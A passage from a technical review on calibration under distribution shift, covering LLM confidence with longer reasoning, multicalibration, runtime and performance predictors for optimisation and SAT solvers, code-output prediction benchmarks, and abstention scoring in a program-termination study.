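Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how long one model reasoned. They gave a distilled 32B model 270 factual and mathematical questions and added "Wait" when it tried to stop early, so that it continued. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose from 41% to 63% and the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80. On the factual questions, the AUROC improved even though accuracy hardly changed. A separate model given the written reasoning could estimate similar confidences. They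 argue that the stated confidence summarizes the alternatives the model considered while reasoning.

The AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so it does not show the better calibration that the paper reports. The model's mean confidence was about 95% for right answers and still about 80% for wrong ones. At 63% accuracy, its overall mean confidence was therefore about 89%, or 26 points above its accuracy. A user could rely on the percentages to pick out the answers most likely to be right, but not to estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

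Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini between low, medium and high. Calibration improved on average with greater effort, although their abstract gives the opposite impression. On GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5% compared with low effort. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose by much more, as the models became surer of their wrong answers. Across five benchmarks, each model's ECE tended to be higher where its accuracy was lower, with correlations ranging from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

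These findings are compatible because longer reasoning improves calibration mainly where it leads to more right answers, and can harm it where it doesn't. Predicting a program's output is closer to mathematics than to recalling facts, since a careful reader can work through the steps, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's good results are consistent with this. But a program can run for far more steps than any model will write out, and the execution-path results give little reason to expect a model's confidence to fall in such cases.

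The newest of these models belong to the Qwen3 family, from spring 2025, so the numbers are not estimates for models current in autumn 2026.

### Recalibrating by group

A single Platt curve adjusts all answers with the same confidence by the same amount, although some kinds of answer may be right much more often than others. Multicalibration instead requires the confidence to be calibrated within each of many groups of answers, which may overlap. One method finds the combination of group and confidence level whose error contributes most to the Brier score, replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until the remaining errors are small.

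Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, form groups from the topic of a question and from the model's written reasoning. Another language model labels each piece of reasoning, for example by whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. They test the method on Qwen3-8B with four sets of knowledge questions.

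One example shows how errors can cancel within a topic. After calibration by topic alone, answers on computer security with a confidence of 70% to 80% had a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. However, accuracy was only 50.0% when the model had compared several plausible answers, and 90.6% when it had not.

Adding the reasoning groups reduced the Brier score on new questions from the same sets by 4.5% to 15.0%, compared with topic groups alone. On the set with the largest improvement, the score fell from 0.163 to 0.139. The raw confidence had scored 0.359 on that set, and most of the total improvement came from ordinary calibration, which replaced each confidence level with its observed accuracy and lowered the score to 0.184.

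Groups based on reasoning might also transfer better than groups based on topic, because a new set of questions can have unfamiliar topics, while reasoning that goes back and forth between two answers may be a sign of unreliability on any topic. Fedorova and colleagues report that their predictors transferred well to the other three sets, though each did best on its own set. They still expect problems when the calibration data don't represent the questions a model gets in use. For program outputs, similar groups might be programs with nested loops, or reasoning that skips some iterations, but their experiments didn't include code.

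Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSym-Cal*, recalibrated confidence in generated code with a small neural network. The network combines a fresh rating of the code by the model that wrote it, the agreement among ten samples, the lengths of the code and the reasoning, and a measure of the code's complexity. They trained it on introductory programming problems and older problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and tested it on problems from other sources. The table gives the ECE of several methods for a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

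| Confidence | Newer LiveCodeBench problems | Data science problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.155 | 0.145 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.085 | 0.091 |
| Model's own estimate of correctness | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.115 | 0.105 |
| Recalibration by code length and complexity | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Combined network | 0.072 | 0.055 |

The combined network has the lowest ECE on both sets, but its lead over recalibration by length and complexity is small, and the table has no margins of error. Liu and colleagues call the newer LiveCodeBench problems out of domain, though earlier problems from the same source were in the training data. The data science problems, which use specialized Python libraries, are therefore a better test of shift. The low errors on them are encouraging, but they are for judging code that a model has written, which may be easier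 or harder than judging a predicted output.

All of these repairs need examples with known outcomes. Spiess and colleagues found that Platt scaling could need more than 64 examples to give a positive skill score, and that it kept improving into the hundreds. Predicted outputs are easy to check by running the program if it finishes quickly and safely, but people most want predictions for programs that are slow, unsafe to run or never finish. A calibration set made from the easily checked programs therefore comes from a different family.

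## Performance predictors tested on unfamiliar problem suites, 2023 to 2026

Most of the studies described so far tested a predictor on instances from the families it was trained on. In continuous optimisation, several groups have instead trained a predictor on one benchmark suite (a published collection of test problems) and tested it on another. The algorithms in this field search for the minimum of a function with several numerical inputs, and can learn about the function only by evaluating it. Performance usually means how close an algorithm gets to the minimum within a fixed number of evaluations, rather than how long it runs.

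### Four suites of test functions

Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Ability of Feature-based Performance Prediction Models*, predicted how well CMA-ES, differential evolution and particle swarm optimisation perform on four suites of functions. BBOB has 24 types of function, each in five versions, and the CEC suites of 2013, 2014 and 2015 have between 15 and 30 functions each. To describe a function, they evaluated it at 8,000 points and calculated 64 features from the results, such as how skewed the values are and how well a simple curve fits them. For each suite and algorithm, they trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of the remaining distance from the minimum after 100,000 evaluations.

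Separately from the forests' errors, they compared the features of each pair of suites with an energy test. If the suites contain k₁ and k₂ functions, the test statistic is

E = k₁k₂/(k₁ + k₂) · (2A − B − C),

where A is the average distance between a function in one suite and a function in the other, and B and C are the average distances within each suite. Suppose there is only one feature, with values 0 and 2 in the first suite and 10 and 12 in the second. Then A is 10, B and C are both 1 (counting each function's zero distance from itself), and E is 18. If both suites had the values 0 and 2, E would be 0. The p-value is the chance of a value at least this large if both suites came from the same distribution.

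| Training suite | p-value with BBOB | With CEC 2013 | With CEC 2014 | With CEC 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBOB | – | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| CEC 2013 | 0.035 | – | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| CEC 2014 | 0.005 | 0.245 | – | 0.690 |
| CEC 2015 | 0.005 | 0.205 | 0.490 | – |

The prediction errors mostly followed this pattern. Forests trained on the 2015 suite had lower errors on the other two CEC suites than on BBOB. Forests trained on BBOB had larger errors on every CEC suite than in training, at least for CMA-ES and particle swarm. Nikolikj and colleagues conclude that when the statistical test finds no significant difference, test errors stay in the same range as training errors. The 2013 suite fits the pattern less well. Based on the table, a forest trained on it should do best on the 2014 suite, but its errors were similar on all three other suites.

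Training error is a demanding standard because it is measured on the functions the forest was trained on. The median training errors were 0.03 to 0.06 on the log scale for BBOB and 0.17 to 0.28 for the CEC suites. A forest normally has higher error on held-out functions even from its own suite, so part of any increase on another suite would have occurred without a shift.

In a second experiment, Nikolikj and colleagues made five artificial suites of 53 to 57 functions by blending pairs of BBOB functions. The energy test showed no significant differences between these suites, and errors were small for every pair of suites. The same procedure selected all five suites from the same pool, so this experiment is close to an ordinary test on familiar problems. Both experiments measured the errors of point predictions, not the coverage of intervals.

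### When features stop helping

Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape Features in Single-Objective Continuous Optimization*, tested whether landscape features help to choose an algorithm for a new type of function. They blended pairs of BBOB functions in different proportions to get 8,280 functions. The candidates were five configurations of differential evolution and five of particle swarm. A random forest predicted how well each configuration would do, and the selector picked the one with the best prediction. The baseline, known as the single best solver, was always the configuration with the best average in training.

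The selector scores 1 if it always picks the best configuration and 0 if it always picks the worst. The table shows how much the standard landscape features improved the median score over the baseline.

| Test functions | All ten configurations | Best two of each algorithm | Differential evolution only | Particle swarm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New versions of familiar blends | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
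| Random selection | 0.039 | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| Blends with one unseen parent type | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

In the hardest test, both parent types were missing from the training data. Cenikj and colleagues report that no feature-based selector beat the baseline on out-of-distribution problems. This must refer to the hardest test, because the selectors still had a small advantage when only one parent type was unseen. They also tried four newer kinds of features, three of them learned by neural networks, but these did no better than the standard ones in the first two tests. Tanabe (2021) had already pointed out in *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* that how hard it is to beat the single best solver depends on the cross-validation method, the available algorithms and the number of inputs.

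Cenikj and colleagues scored the selector's choices, not the size of its prediction errors or the coverage of any interval, so a tie with the baseline does not show whether the predictor was well calibrated. A well-calibrated predictor with no information about a new function would predict each configuration's average performance, and so would tie by picking the single best solver every time. An overconfident predictor could also tie if its good and bad choices cancelled out.

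They also compared features with performance directly, using pairs drawn from 1,000 of the blended functions. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.6 for almost all pairs. Functions with more similar features generally had more similar algorithm performance only when the feature similarity exceeded 0.98. Features may therefore be of little use to a predictor unless it was trained on a nearly identical function.

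### Similarity as a warning

Before relying on predictions for a new family, a user could test whether the features of a few dozen new instances differ significantly from those of the training instances. If they do, the user could run the solver on some of the new instances to recalibrate the intervals, or use a strategy that needs no prediction. This test could detect shifts that a random forest's own variance misses, since that variance stops changing outside the training range.

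The test would have been wrong for CMA-ES in the experiments of Nikolikj and colleagues. The 2013 and 2014 suites had similar features, with a p-value of 0.245 when the forest trained on the 2014 suite. Forests trained on the 2014 suite transferred well to the 2013 suite for differential evolution and particle swarm, but for CMA-ES their errors on the 2013 suite were about as bad as those on BBOB. CMA-ES was the only one of the three algorithms that performed significantly differently on the two suites. A function's features are the same whichever algorithm runs on it, so no test based only on these features could have been right for all three algorithms.

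*Assessing the Generalizability of a Performance Predictive Model* (2023), from the same group, also reports this problem. It clusters the functions of all suites and compares suites by the share of their functions in each cluster. All the CEC suites looked very similar by that measure, so the energy test is more sensitive than this method.

The effect on a solver's runtime intervals could be severe. Suppose a model's 90% intervals run from a quarter of the predicted runtime to four times it, and its errors are normally distributed on the log scale. Suppose also that a new family of formulas has the same distribution of features but takes ten times as long to solve. The similarity test would detect no difference and the intervals would stay the same width, but their coverage would drop to about 14%. Weighting calibration instances by their likelihood ratio wouldn't help, because the ratio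 would be 1 everywhere.

The test can also raise false alarms. It found that BBOB and the 2015 suite differed significantly from the 2013 suite and that the 2014 suite did not, but forests trained on the 2013 suite did about equally well on all three. The result can also depend on which suite the forest trains on, because that suite sets the scale of the features. Comparing the 2013 and 2015 suites gives a p-value of 0.005 if the forest trains on the 2013 suite and 0.205 if it trains on the 2015 suite.

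A p-value also doesn't measure how large a difference is. For suites of 15 and 27 functions, the factor k₁k₂/(k₁ + k₂) is about 10. With a hundred times as many functions in each suite, it would be about 960, so even a slight difference would be significant. But with only 15 functions and 64 features, a large p-value may just mean there were too few functions to detect a difference.

To explain the CMA-ES result, Nikolikj and colleagues compared the algorithm's performance on the two suites. Such a comparison would detect some of the shifts that features miss, but it requires running the algorithm on the new suite.

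### A hundred thousand SAT formulas

Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *GraphBench*, introduced a collection of graph prediction tasks that includes what they believe is the largest data set for predicting the runtimes of SAT solvers. It has 107,866 formulas and eleven solvers:

| Source | Formulas |
|---|---|
| AClib, a library for tuning algorithms | 33,955 |
| SAT competitions | 31,024 |
| Generator of formulas with community structure | 29,994 |
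| Generator of random circuits | 8,020 |
| Attacks on cryptographic hash functions | 4,873 |

These sources would allow a demanding test of transfer, such as leaving all the cryptographic formulas out of training. GraphBench uses later dates or larger graphs for testing in some of its other tasks. For SAT, however, Stoll and colleagues describe a single fixed split into training, validation and test formulas, and do not mention leaving out a source. They measure the error of point predictions and the quality of solver choices, but not interval coverage.

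The next table shows root mean squared errors on the base-10 log scale for small formulas (up to 3,000 variables and 15,000 clauses). XGBoost, a gradient-boosting method, uses the same kind of hand-made features as SATzilla. The graph neural networks receive only the formula's structure.

| Solver | XGBoost | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Kissat | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| BreakIDKissat | 0.67 | 0.58 |
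| KissatMABDC | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| AMSAT | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Errors of 0.51 and 0.64 correspond to factors of about 3.2 and 4.4 in runtime. Stoll and colleagues believe they are the first to outperform SATzilla's features at runtime prediction. The last column somewhat overstates the networks' performance, since it shows the best of up to 14 combinations of network and graph type for each solver. The combination with an error of 0.51 for Kissat had an error of 0.86 for KissatMABDC, worse than XGBoost. The networks also ran out of memory on larger formulas, where XGBoost's errors stayed between 0.62 and 0.69.

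Stoll and colleagues predict PAR10 scores, which complicates any later measurement of coverage. With a cutoff of 5,000 seconds, a timeout counts as 50,000 seconds, and no formula has a recorded value between 5,000 and 50,000 seconds. An interval that covers the recorded value of a timed-out run may not cover the time the solver would have needed.

The solver selection scores reverse the scale used for Run2Survive, so 0 means matching the single best solver and 1 means a perfect choice for every formula. On small formulas, the best network scored 0.48, and a forest that predicts the difference in runtime between each pair of solvers scored 0.38. A forest that directly predicts which solver is fastest scored −0.44, so it did worse than always using the single best solver, even without a deliberate distribution shift.

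The networks choose a solver by giving each one a probability, but these are not the probabilities that each solver is fastest. The training loss is the squared difference between the average runtime under the network's probabilities and the fastest solver's runtime. Suppose that among formulas the network can't tell apart, solver A is faster by 10 seconds on 80% and solver B is faster by 100 seconds on the other 20%. If the network gives A a probability p, the expected loss is

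0.8 · (10(1 − p))² + 0.2 · (100p)²,

which is smallest at p = 0.04, although A is the faster solver 80% of the time. If both differences were 10 seconds, the loss would be proportional to the Brier score and the best p would be 0.8. A reliability curve for these probabilities would therefore look badly miscalibrated even if the network had learned its task perfectly.

### Predicting cost from source code

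In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 300 million parameters to predict a program's memory use and running time from its text, writing each number digit by digit. The model needs no hand-made features, so it can accept programs in languages that were not in its training data.

The training data include about 99,000 Python solutions to programming problems with their peak memory use, 12,650 small GPU programs with their running times, and 7.4 million programs in 37 languages from the CodeNet collection with their memory use. They also include about 520,000 descriptions of neural networks, mostly with the accuracy each network reached after training.

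Akhauri and colleagues mainly report the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual orders of the programs match and 0 if they are unrelated. It was above 0.9 for the Python solutions and about 0.5 for the GPU programs. For CodeNet, it ranged from 0.35 for PHP to 0.75 for C++. For two Python solutions to the same problem, the model predicted 5,488 and 10,490 bytes, and the actual values were 5,464 and 9,672. Multiplying every prediction by ten would not change the Spearman correlation, so it is even less informative about calibration than an ordinary error measure.

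Four models were each trained on 482,000 CodeNet programs and tested on eight unseen languages, including Fortran, JavaScript and Perl. Every training set had 15,000 programs in each of Go, Haskell and Rust, and the rest came from one to six other languages. The table averages the correlations reported for individual languages.

| Other training languages | Go, Haskell and Rust | Eight unseen languages |
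|---|---|---|
| C++ | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| C++, Python | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| C++, Python, Java, Ruby | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| C++, Python, Java, Ruby, C#, C | 0.57 | 0.37 |

The models ranked programs in unseen languages much better than chance, but less well than programs in Go, Haskell and Rust. The unseen languages may also be harder, since the main model, which trained on all eleven languages, averaged 0.63 on Go, Haskell and Rust and 0.54 on the other eight. That gap is about half as large as the one in the first row. Training on more languages didn't help. Akhauri and colleagues suggest that the variety of problems matters more than the variety of languages.

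The training and test programs in the CodeNet experiments answer the same questions, so the experiments don't test new problems. CodeNet also doesn't provide the inputs on which the programs ran, which Akhauri and colleagues say makes it impossible to predict memory use for a new question. The model can instead use other people's answers to a question to learn how much memory that question usually takes. A program in an unseen language can therefore still have a familiar workload.

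Extra training on a new family helped in some cases but not others. The main model had seen few examples from two families of neural networks and ranked their accuracies poorly, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.17. Training on 1,000 more examples from each family raised these to about 0.5. But training on 1,024 extra C++ programs lowered the correlation for C++ from 0.73 to 0.60, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it had learned. Recalibrating the outputs with an increasing function avoids this risk.

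The model can also predict a distribution. Akhauri and colleagues sample 64 numbers for each program and use the median as the prediction. They mention that the samples could quantify uncertainty, and they plot some predicted densities for neural networks, but they report rank correlations rather than coverage.

The same samples would be enough for a simple coverage test. If the predicted distribution is right, the actual value is equally likely to fall in any of the 65 intervals created by the 64 sorted samples, including the two open-ended ones. The range from the third-smallest to the third-largest sample spans 59 of these intervals, so it should contain the actual value 59/65, or about 91%, of the time. Measuring how often it does so for each unseen language would show whether the samples spread out enough when the model becomes less accurate.

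### Leaving out a whole family

None of the SAT or mixed integer programming studies described so far measured how often runtime intervals cover the actual runtime on a problem family left out of training. Liu and colleagues came closest when they tested intervals for database queries on new workloads and found much lower coverage. *Online Estimation of SAT Solving Runtime* (2009) reports the share of predictions within a given factor of the true cost. This resembles coverage, but the model did not predict that share in advance, and the test formulas came from the same three sets as the training formulas. *ML Supported Predictions for SAT Solvers Performance* (2021) limits its classifier of fast and slow runs to formulas with features similar to those in training and leaves larger problems for future work.

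Data for testing predictors on unfamiliar problem families already exist. *The Fractal Dimension of SAT Formulas* (2013) uses 600 competition formulas in 20 families to test features and solver selection. It leaves out one formula at a time, so the training set usually still contains other formulas from the test formula's family. The database of Iser and Jabs, which supplied GraphBench's competition formulas, can store family labels. For mixed integer programming, Hutter and colleagues pooled two sets from computational sustainability and one from combinatorial auctions, but one could also train on two of these sets and test on the third.

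For each family in turn, the missing experiment would have these steps:

1. Fit the runtime model on the other families, and calibrate 90% intervals on held-out instances from those families.
2. Run the solver on instances from the family left out, and record the share of runtimes inside their intervals, along with the width of the intervals.
3. Record the same two numbers for new instances from the training families, to separate the effect of the shift from ordinary miscalibration.
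4. Compare the features of the two groups with a similarity test, to find out whether its warnings predict a loss of coverage.

Unfinished runs often leave it unclear whether a predicted interval contained the true runtime, so the experiment should either report the lowest and highest coverage consistent with the data or let some runs continue longer.

Tests that leave out one family also depend on how the families are chosen. *The Fractal Dimension of SAT Formulas* notes that some competition families are too broad, and that a different encoding of the same problem can substantially change a solver's performance. If two families contained the same problem from different sources, leaving one out would hardly test a predictor on unfamiliar problems.

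The number of families limits the precision of the result more than the number of formulas does. With 30 formulas per family, measured coverage in a family whose true coverage is 90% would typically be off by 5 or 6 percentage points. If true coverage varied between families with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 20 families would have a standard error of at least 4 points, however many formulas each family contained.

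## Harder programs, misleading code and termination: confidence under shift, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who test language models on code have recently kept the task the same and changed the family of programs, which few solver studies did. Most recorded only whether the answers were right, not how confident the models were. A study of program termination also let models abstain, which gives some indirect evidence about confidence.

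### Misleading names and comments

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the code in 800 questions from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench without changing its behavior, and ran every rewritten program to check this. The correct answers stayed the same, so a model that followed the code's logic would have lost no accuracy.

The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when 17 models predicted the outputs of altered programs without writing out their reasoning. On the unaltered programs, their accuracy averaged 59% on CRUXEval and 54% on LiveCodeBench.

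| Change to the code | Loss on CRUXEval | Loss on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless names for functions and variables | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Needlessly complicated conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Irrelevant extra code | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three of these changes | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| False comments about what the code does | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False statements that the program prints | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| A plausible but false hint about the result | 7.1 | 17.8 |

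New names did little harm on CRUXEval because its functions already have the uninformative name "f". On LiveCodeBench, the original names describe what the functions do, and the models evidently relied on them.

Step-by-step reasoning made the models more robust. The average loss fell from 25% to 15% of the original accuracy with all three structural changes, and from 20% to 6% with false hints. Models trained to reason at length varied a lot in robustness. On LiveCodeBench, false hints lowered the accuracy of o3-mini from 99% to 79% at low reasoning effort and from 100% to 72% at high effort. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about one point or less.

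A user can remove comments automatically, without running the program, before asking for a prediction. Telling the model to ignore them is less effective. On LiveCodeBench programs with false comments, this instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 70% to 82%, compared with 92% on the clean code.

The abstract also reports that the changes "reduce output confidence" in reasoning models. The evidence is a count of words such as "hmm" and "wait" in one QwQ-32B answer. The model computed the right output, then kept rechecking it against a false hint until it produced little except "Hmm". It wrote more than 32,000 tokens in this way on four of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions. Hesitation words might predict mistakes, but Lam and colleagues did not turn them into a probability or compare them with accuracy across questions.

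### From exercises to real projects

Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues introduced RE2-Bench, which sorts 1,200 Python problems by complexity, in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025). They rated each problem on nine measures, including the number of paths through the code, the depth of nesting and the number of calls to outside libraries. A problem has high complexity if it is in the top quarter on at least six measures, and low complexity if it is in the bottom quarter on at least six. Every high-complexity problem comes from a real software project, and none comes from CRUXEval or the other earlier benchmarks they used.

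Five models, each in a stronger and a weaker reasoning version, were tested on 250 problems of each kind. Average accuracy at predicting outputs was 72.29% on the low-complexity problems and 36.13% on the high-complexity ones. Gemini 3 Pro did best on both, with 78% and 44%.

The form of the answer adds to the difficulty. Functions in real projects often return objects with many fields, and one wrong field makes the whole answer wrong. The prompts therefore included an outline of the output with the values left blank. Without it, the accuracy of the five stronger versions fell from 39% to 24% on high-complexity problems, but only from 74% to 72% on the others. Mistaking the output's type also counts as an error, as when a model predicted the number 0 where the program returned the text "0". A model's confidence has to measure how likely the answer is to be exactly right, or it will look too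 high even when the model judges correctly that it has followed the program's logic.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context*, compared 135 problems from ten widely used Python projects with 135 from CRUXEval. This smaller benchmark, R2Eval, shows an even larger drop in output prediction:

| Model | CRUXEval | R2Eval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.9% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.9% | 34.1% |
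| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.4% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 50.4% | 20.7% |
| Average | 80.4% | 28.2% |

The best and worst models are 41 points apart on CRUXEval but only 13 on R2Eval. o4-mini was right 92% of the time on short functions but 28% of the time on project code, a drop that users could not have predicted from the first figure alone.

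In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7B model for correctly tracking the values of variables as well as for predicting the final output. This training raised its average accuracy on three familiar benchmarks, CRUXEval, LiveCodeBench and REval, from 70% to 83%. The reward doesn't depend on any stated probability, so it doesn't directly train the model to be calibrated. None of the three benchmarks uses code from real projects.

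### A lower bound on the calibration error

RE2-Bench and R2Eval report accuracy without confidence, so nobody can calculate an expected calibration error (ECE) from their results. But accuracy does limit how low the ECE can be for any given mean confidence. Suppose bin b contains n_b of the n predictions, with average confidence c_b and accuracy a_b. Then

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |c_b − a_b| ≥ |Σ (n_b/n) · (c_b − a_b)| = |mean confidence − accuracy|.

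The inequality holds because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the second sum but not in the first. The two sides are equal if no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident.

Suppose a model's mean confidence on RE2-Bench's low-complexity problems is 72%, equal to the average accuracy there. If its mean confidence stays at 72% on the high-complexity problems and its accuracy falls to 36%, its ECE is at least 0.36. If its confidence is 72% on every one of those answers, its Brier score is also 0.36, compared with 0.23 for a constant forecast of 36%. On R2Eval, a model with average accuracy whose mean confidence still matched its CRUXEval accuracy would have an ECE of at least 0.52. For o4-mini, this lower bound would be 0.64.

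In the earlier study of stated confidence, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 39 points between REval and CRUXEval, while its mean confidence fell by only 6. By the bound, its ECE on CRUXEval was at least 0.31. Confidence also seems likely to fall too little on project code, but this would have to be measured. If confidence fell exactly as far as accuracy, the bound would be zero, but the model could still be miscalibrated.

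### Does the program terminate?

Termination is harder to check than a predicted output, because a program that is still running might halt later, and one that finishes has been shown to halt only on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, asked five language models whether C programs terminate on all inputs. The 2,328 programs came from SV-COMP 2025, a competition for software verification tools, and 66% of them do terminate on all inputs. A model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown".

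If a model predicts that a program does not terminate, it must also supply a witness, a graph that describes an infinite path through the program. For example, a loop that adds 2 to x as long as x is even will never end if x starts even. The witness for this loop describes a path from the start of the program into the loop and around it. A conventional verification tool then checks whether the program can follow that path.

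The competition's scoring penalizes mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Only 41% of correct "does not terminate" answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a valid witness. The share was 31% for CWM (a 32B model trained on how programs execute), 27% for GPT-4o and 25% for Qwen3-32B. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but didn't describe a real infinite path.

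Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of explanation, a logical condition describing the inputs that make a program run forever. On 40 short programs, Claude gave the right condition 87% of the time and a valid witness 80% of the time. On another 40 programs whose conditions involve products or squares, it succeeded 77% of the time. The study compared these conditions with handwritten ones, so the test can't certify an answer about a program that nobody has analyzed.

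### When an answer is worth the risk

The scoring determines how confident a model has to be before it should answer. If the probability that the program terminates is p, answering "terminates" has an expected score of

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32,

which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 0.941. Let q be the probability that the program does not terminate and v the chance that a correct "does not terminate" comes with a valid witness. That answer has an expected score of

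vq − 16(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above 16/(16 + v). With v = 0.41, the threshold is 0.975. With Qwen3-32B's 0.25, it is 0.985. GPT-5 should therefore answer "unknown" whenever the probability of termination is between 0.025 and 0.941.

With thresholds this high, small calibration errors matter. If a model gives a program a 0.97 probability of terminating, the expected gain from answering is about 1 point. If only 90% of such programs terminate, answering loses 1.4 points on average.

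The prompt stated, without giving these point values, that mistakes lose points, that a wrong "terminates" loses the most, and that "unknown" is the safe choice when a model isn't confident. Qwen3-32B still answered "unknown" only 2% of the time.

A model with access to the witness checker could avoid most of the risk in answering "does not terminate" by checking its witness first and answering "unknown" if the check fails. It would lose no points by doing this, because a correct answer with an invalid witness scores zero anyway, and a reliable checker would eliminate the 16-point penalties. NeuRes uses checked certificates of satisfiability in a similar way. A wrong "terminates" answer carries a larger penalty, but the task requires no such certificate for it, so a model giving that answer has to rely on a probability.

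### Answering only when ten samples agree

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how often it gives the same answer. Sultan and colleagues generated 20 answers per program and selected ten at random, repeating the selection 100 times. Their rule returns an answer only if the ten samples don't contradict each other, and otherwise returns "unknown". It ignores "unknown" samples, so an answer can be based on fewer than ten samples.

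| Model | Score, single answer | Score, ten samples | Abstentions, single answer | Abstentions, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

The highest possible score is 4,079. The competition's three best verification tools scored 3,685, 3,334 and 2,219, so GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third. The comparison is approximate, because the models did not take part in the competition and had different computing resources from the tools. The models' scores may also be slightly too low, because the study used only one witness checker, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers does.

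The size of the gains is hard to interpret because the total gives equal weight to four categories that range from 34 to 1,820 programs. By the study's formula, one wrong "terminates" subtracts 32/34 × 2,328/4 ≈ 548 points in the smallest category, but about 10 in the largest. Avoiding five such mistakes in the smallest category would be enough to explain Qwen3-32B's gain of 2,670 points. The weights don't affect the thresholds, since they multiply gains and losses by the same factor.

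### Is agreement calibrated?

Sultan and colleagues write that the small difference between GPT-5's two scores implies better calibration, and they treat the abstention rate as a measure of calibration. Neither inference is safe, because a model that always gives the same answer gets the same score under both rules and never abstains, however often it is wrong. The paper doesn't include a reliability curve showing how often answers are correct at each level of agreement.

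Their other results do allow a rough estimate of how often unanimous answers were right. For each class, they report an F1 score, which combines the share of that class the model identified with the share of its answers naming that class that were correct. They count "unknown" as a mistake. Suppose this means that it counts as naming the wrong class. If a model correctly identifies a terminating and b non-terminating programs and fails on the other E, then

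x = 1 − F1(terminates) = E/(2a + E) and y = 1 − F1(does not terminate) = E/(2b + E).

Adding 1/x and 1/y gives 2(a + b + E)/E, so the share of programs the model failed on is 2xy/(x + y). With ten samples, Qwen3-32B's F1 scores were 0.83 and 0.59, so x is 0.17, y is 0.41 and the share is 24%. It abstained on 23% of programs, so it gave a wrong answer on about 1%. The next table repeats this calculation for all five models, allowing for rounding in the ten-sample results.

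| Model | Wrong share of single answers | Wrong share of unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | About 2% | Under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 2% | Under 1% |
| CWM | About 7% | Under 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | About 12% | Under 3% |
| GPT-4o | About 13% | 6% to 9% |

(If "unknown" instead counted as belonging to neither class, at least 12% of Qwen3-32B's unanimous answers would have been wrong, which is hard to reconcile with its high score.)

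Agreement was informative on these programs, especially for Qwen3-32B. Unanimous answers from the four reasoning models were reliable enough, on average, to be worth giving, although the estimates don't separate the two kinds of answer, which have different thresholds. GPT-4o's unanimous answers were right only 91% to 94% of the time, so a user who treated them as certain would have been overconfident by 6 to 9 percentage points.

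Unanimity can be much less reliable on other programs, because samples from one model may share an error. If each sample were independently right with probability 0.7, ten samples would all be right 2.8% of the time and all wrong about six times in a million, so unanimous answers would almost never be wrong. Suppose instead that a model is right in 99% of samples on 80% of the programs, wrong in 99% of samples on another 10%, and evenly split on the rest. Ten samples then agree on about 81% of the programs, and the answer is right for only 89% of those. Answering "terminates" at that accuracy loses 1.8 points on average. With a hundred samples, unanimous answers would be rarer but no more accurate.

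The false hints in CodeCrash suggest how such shared errors could arise, since every answer sampled for a question comes from a prompt with the same misleading comment. If o3-mini consistently follows a hint, ten samples will repeat the same mistake. Lam and colleagues took only one sample per question from the reasoning models, so their results can't show how often this happens.

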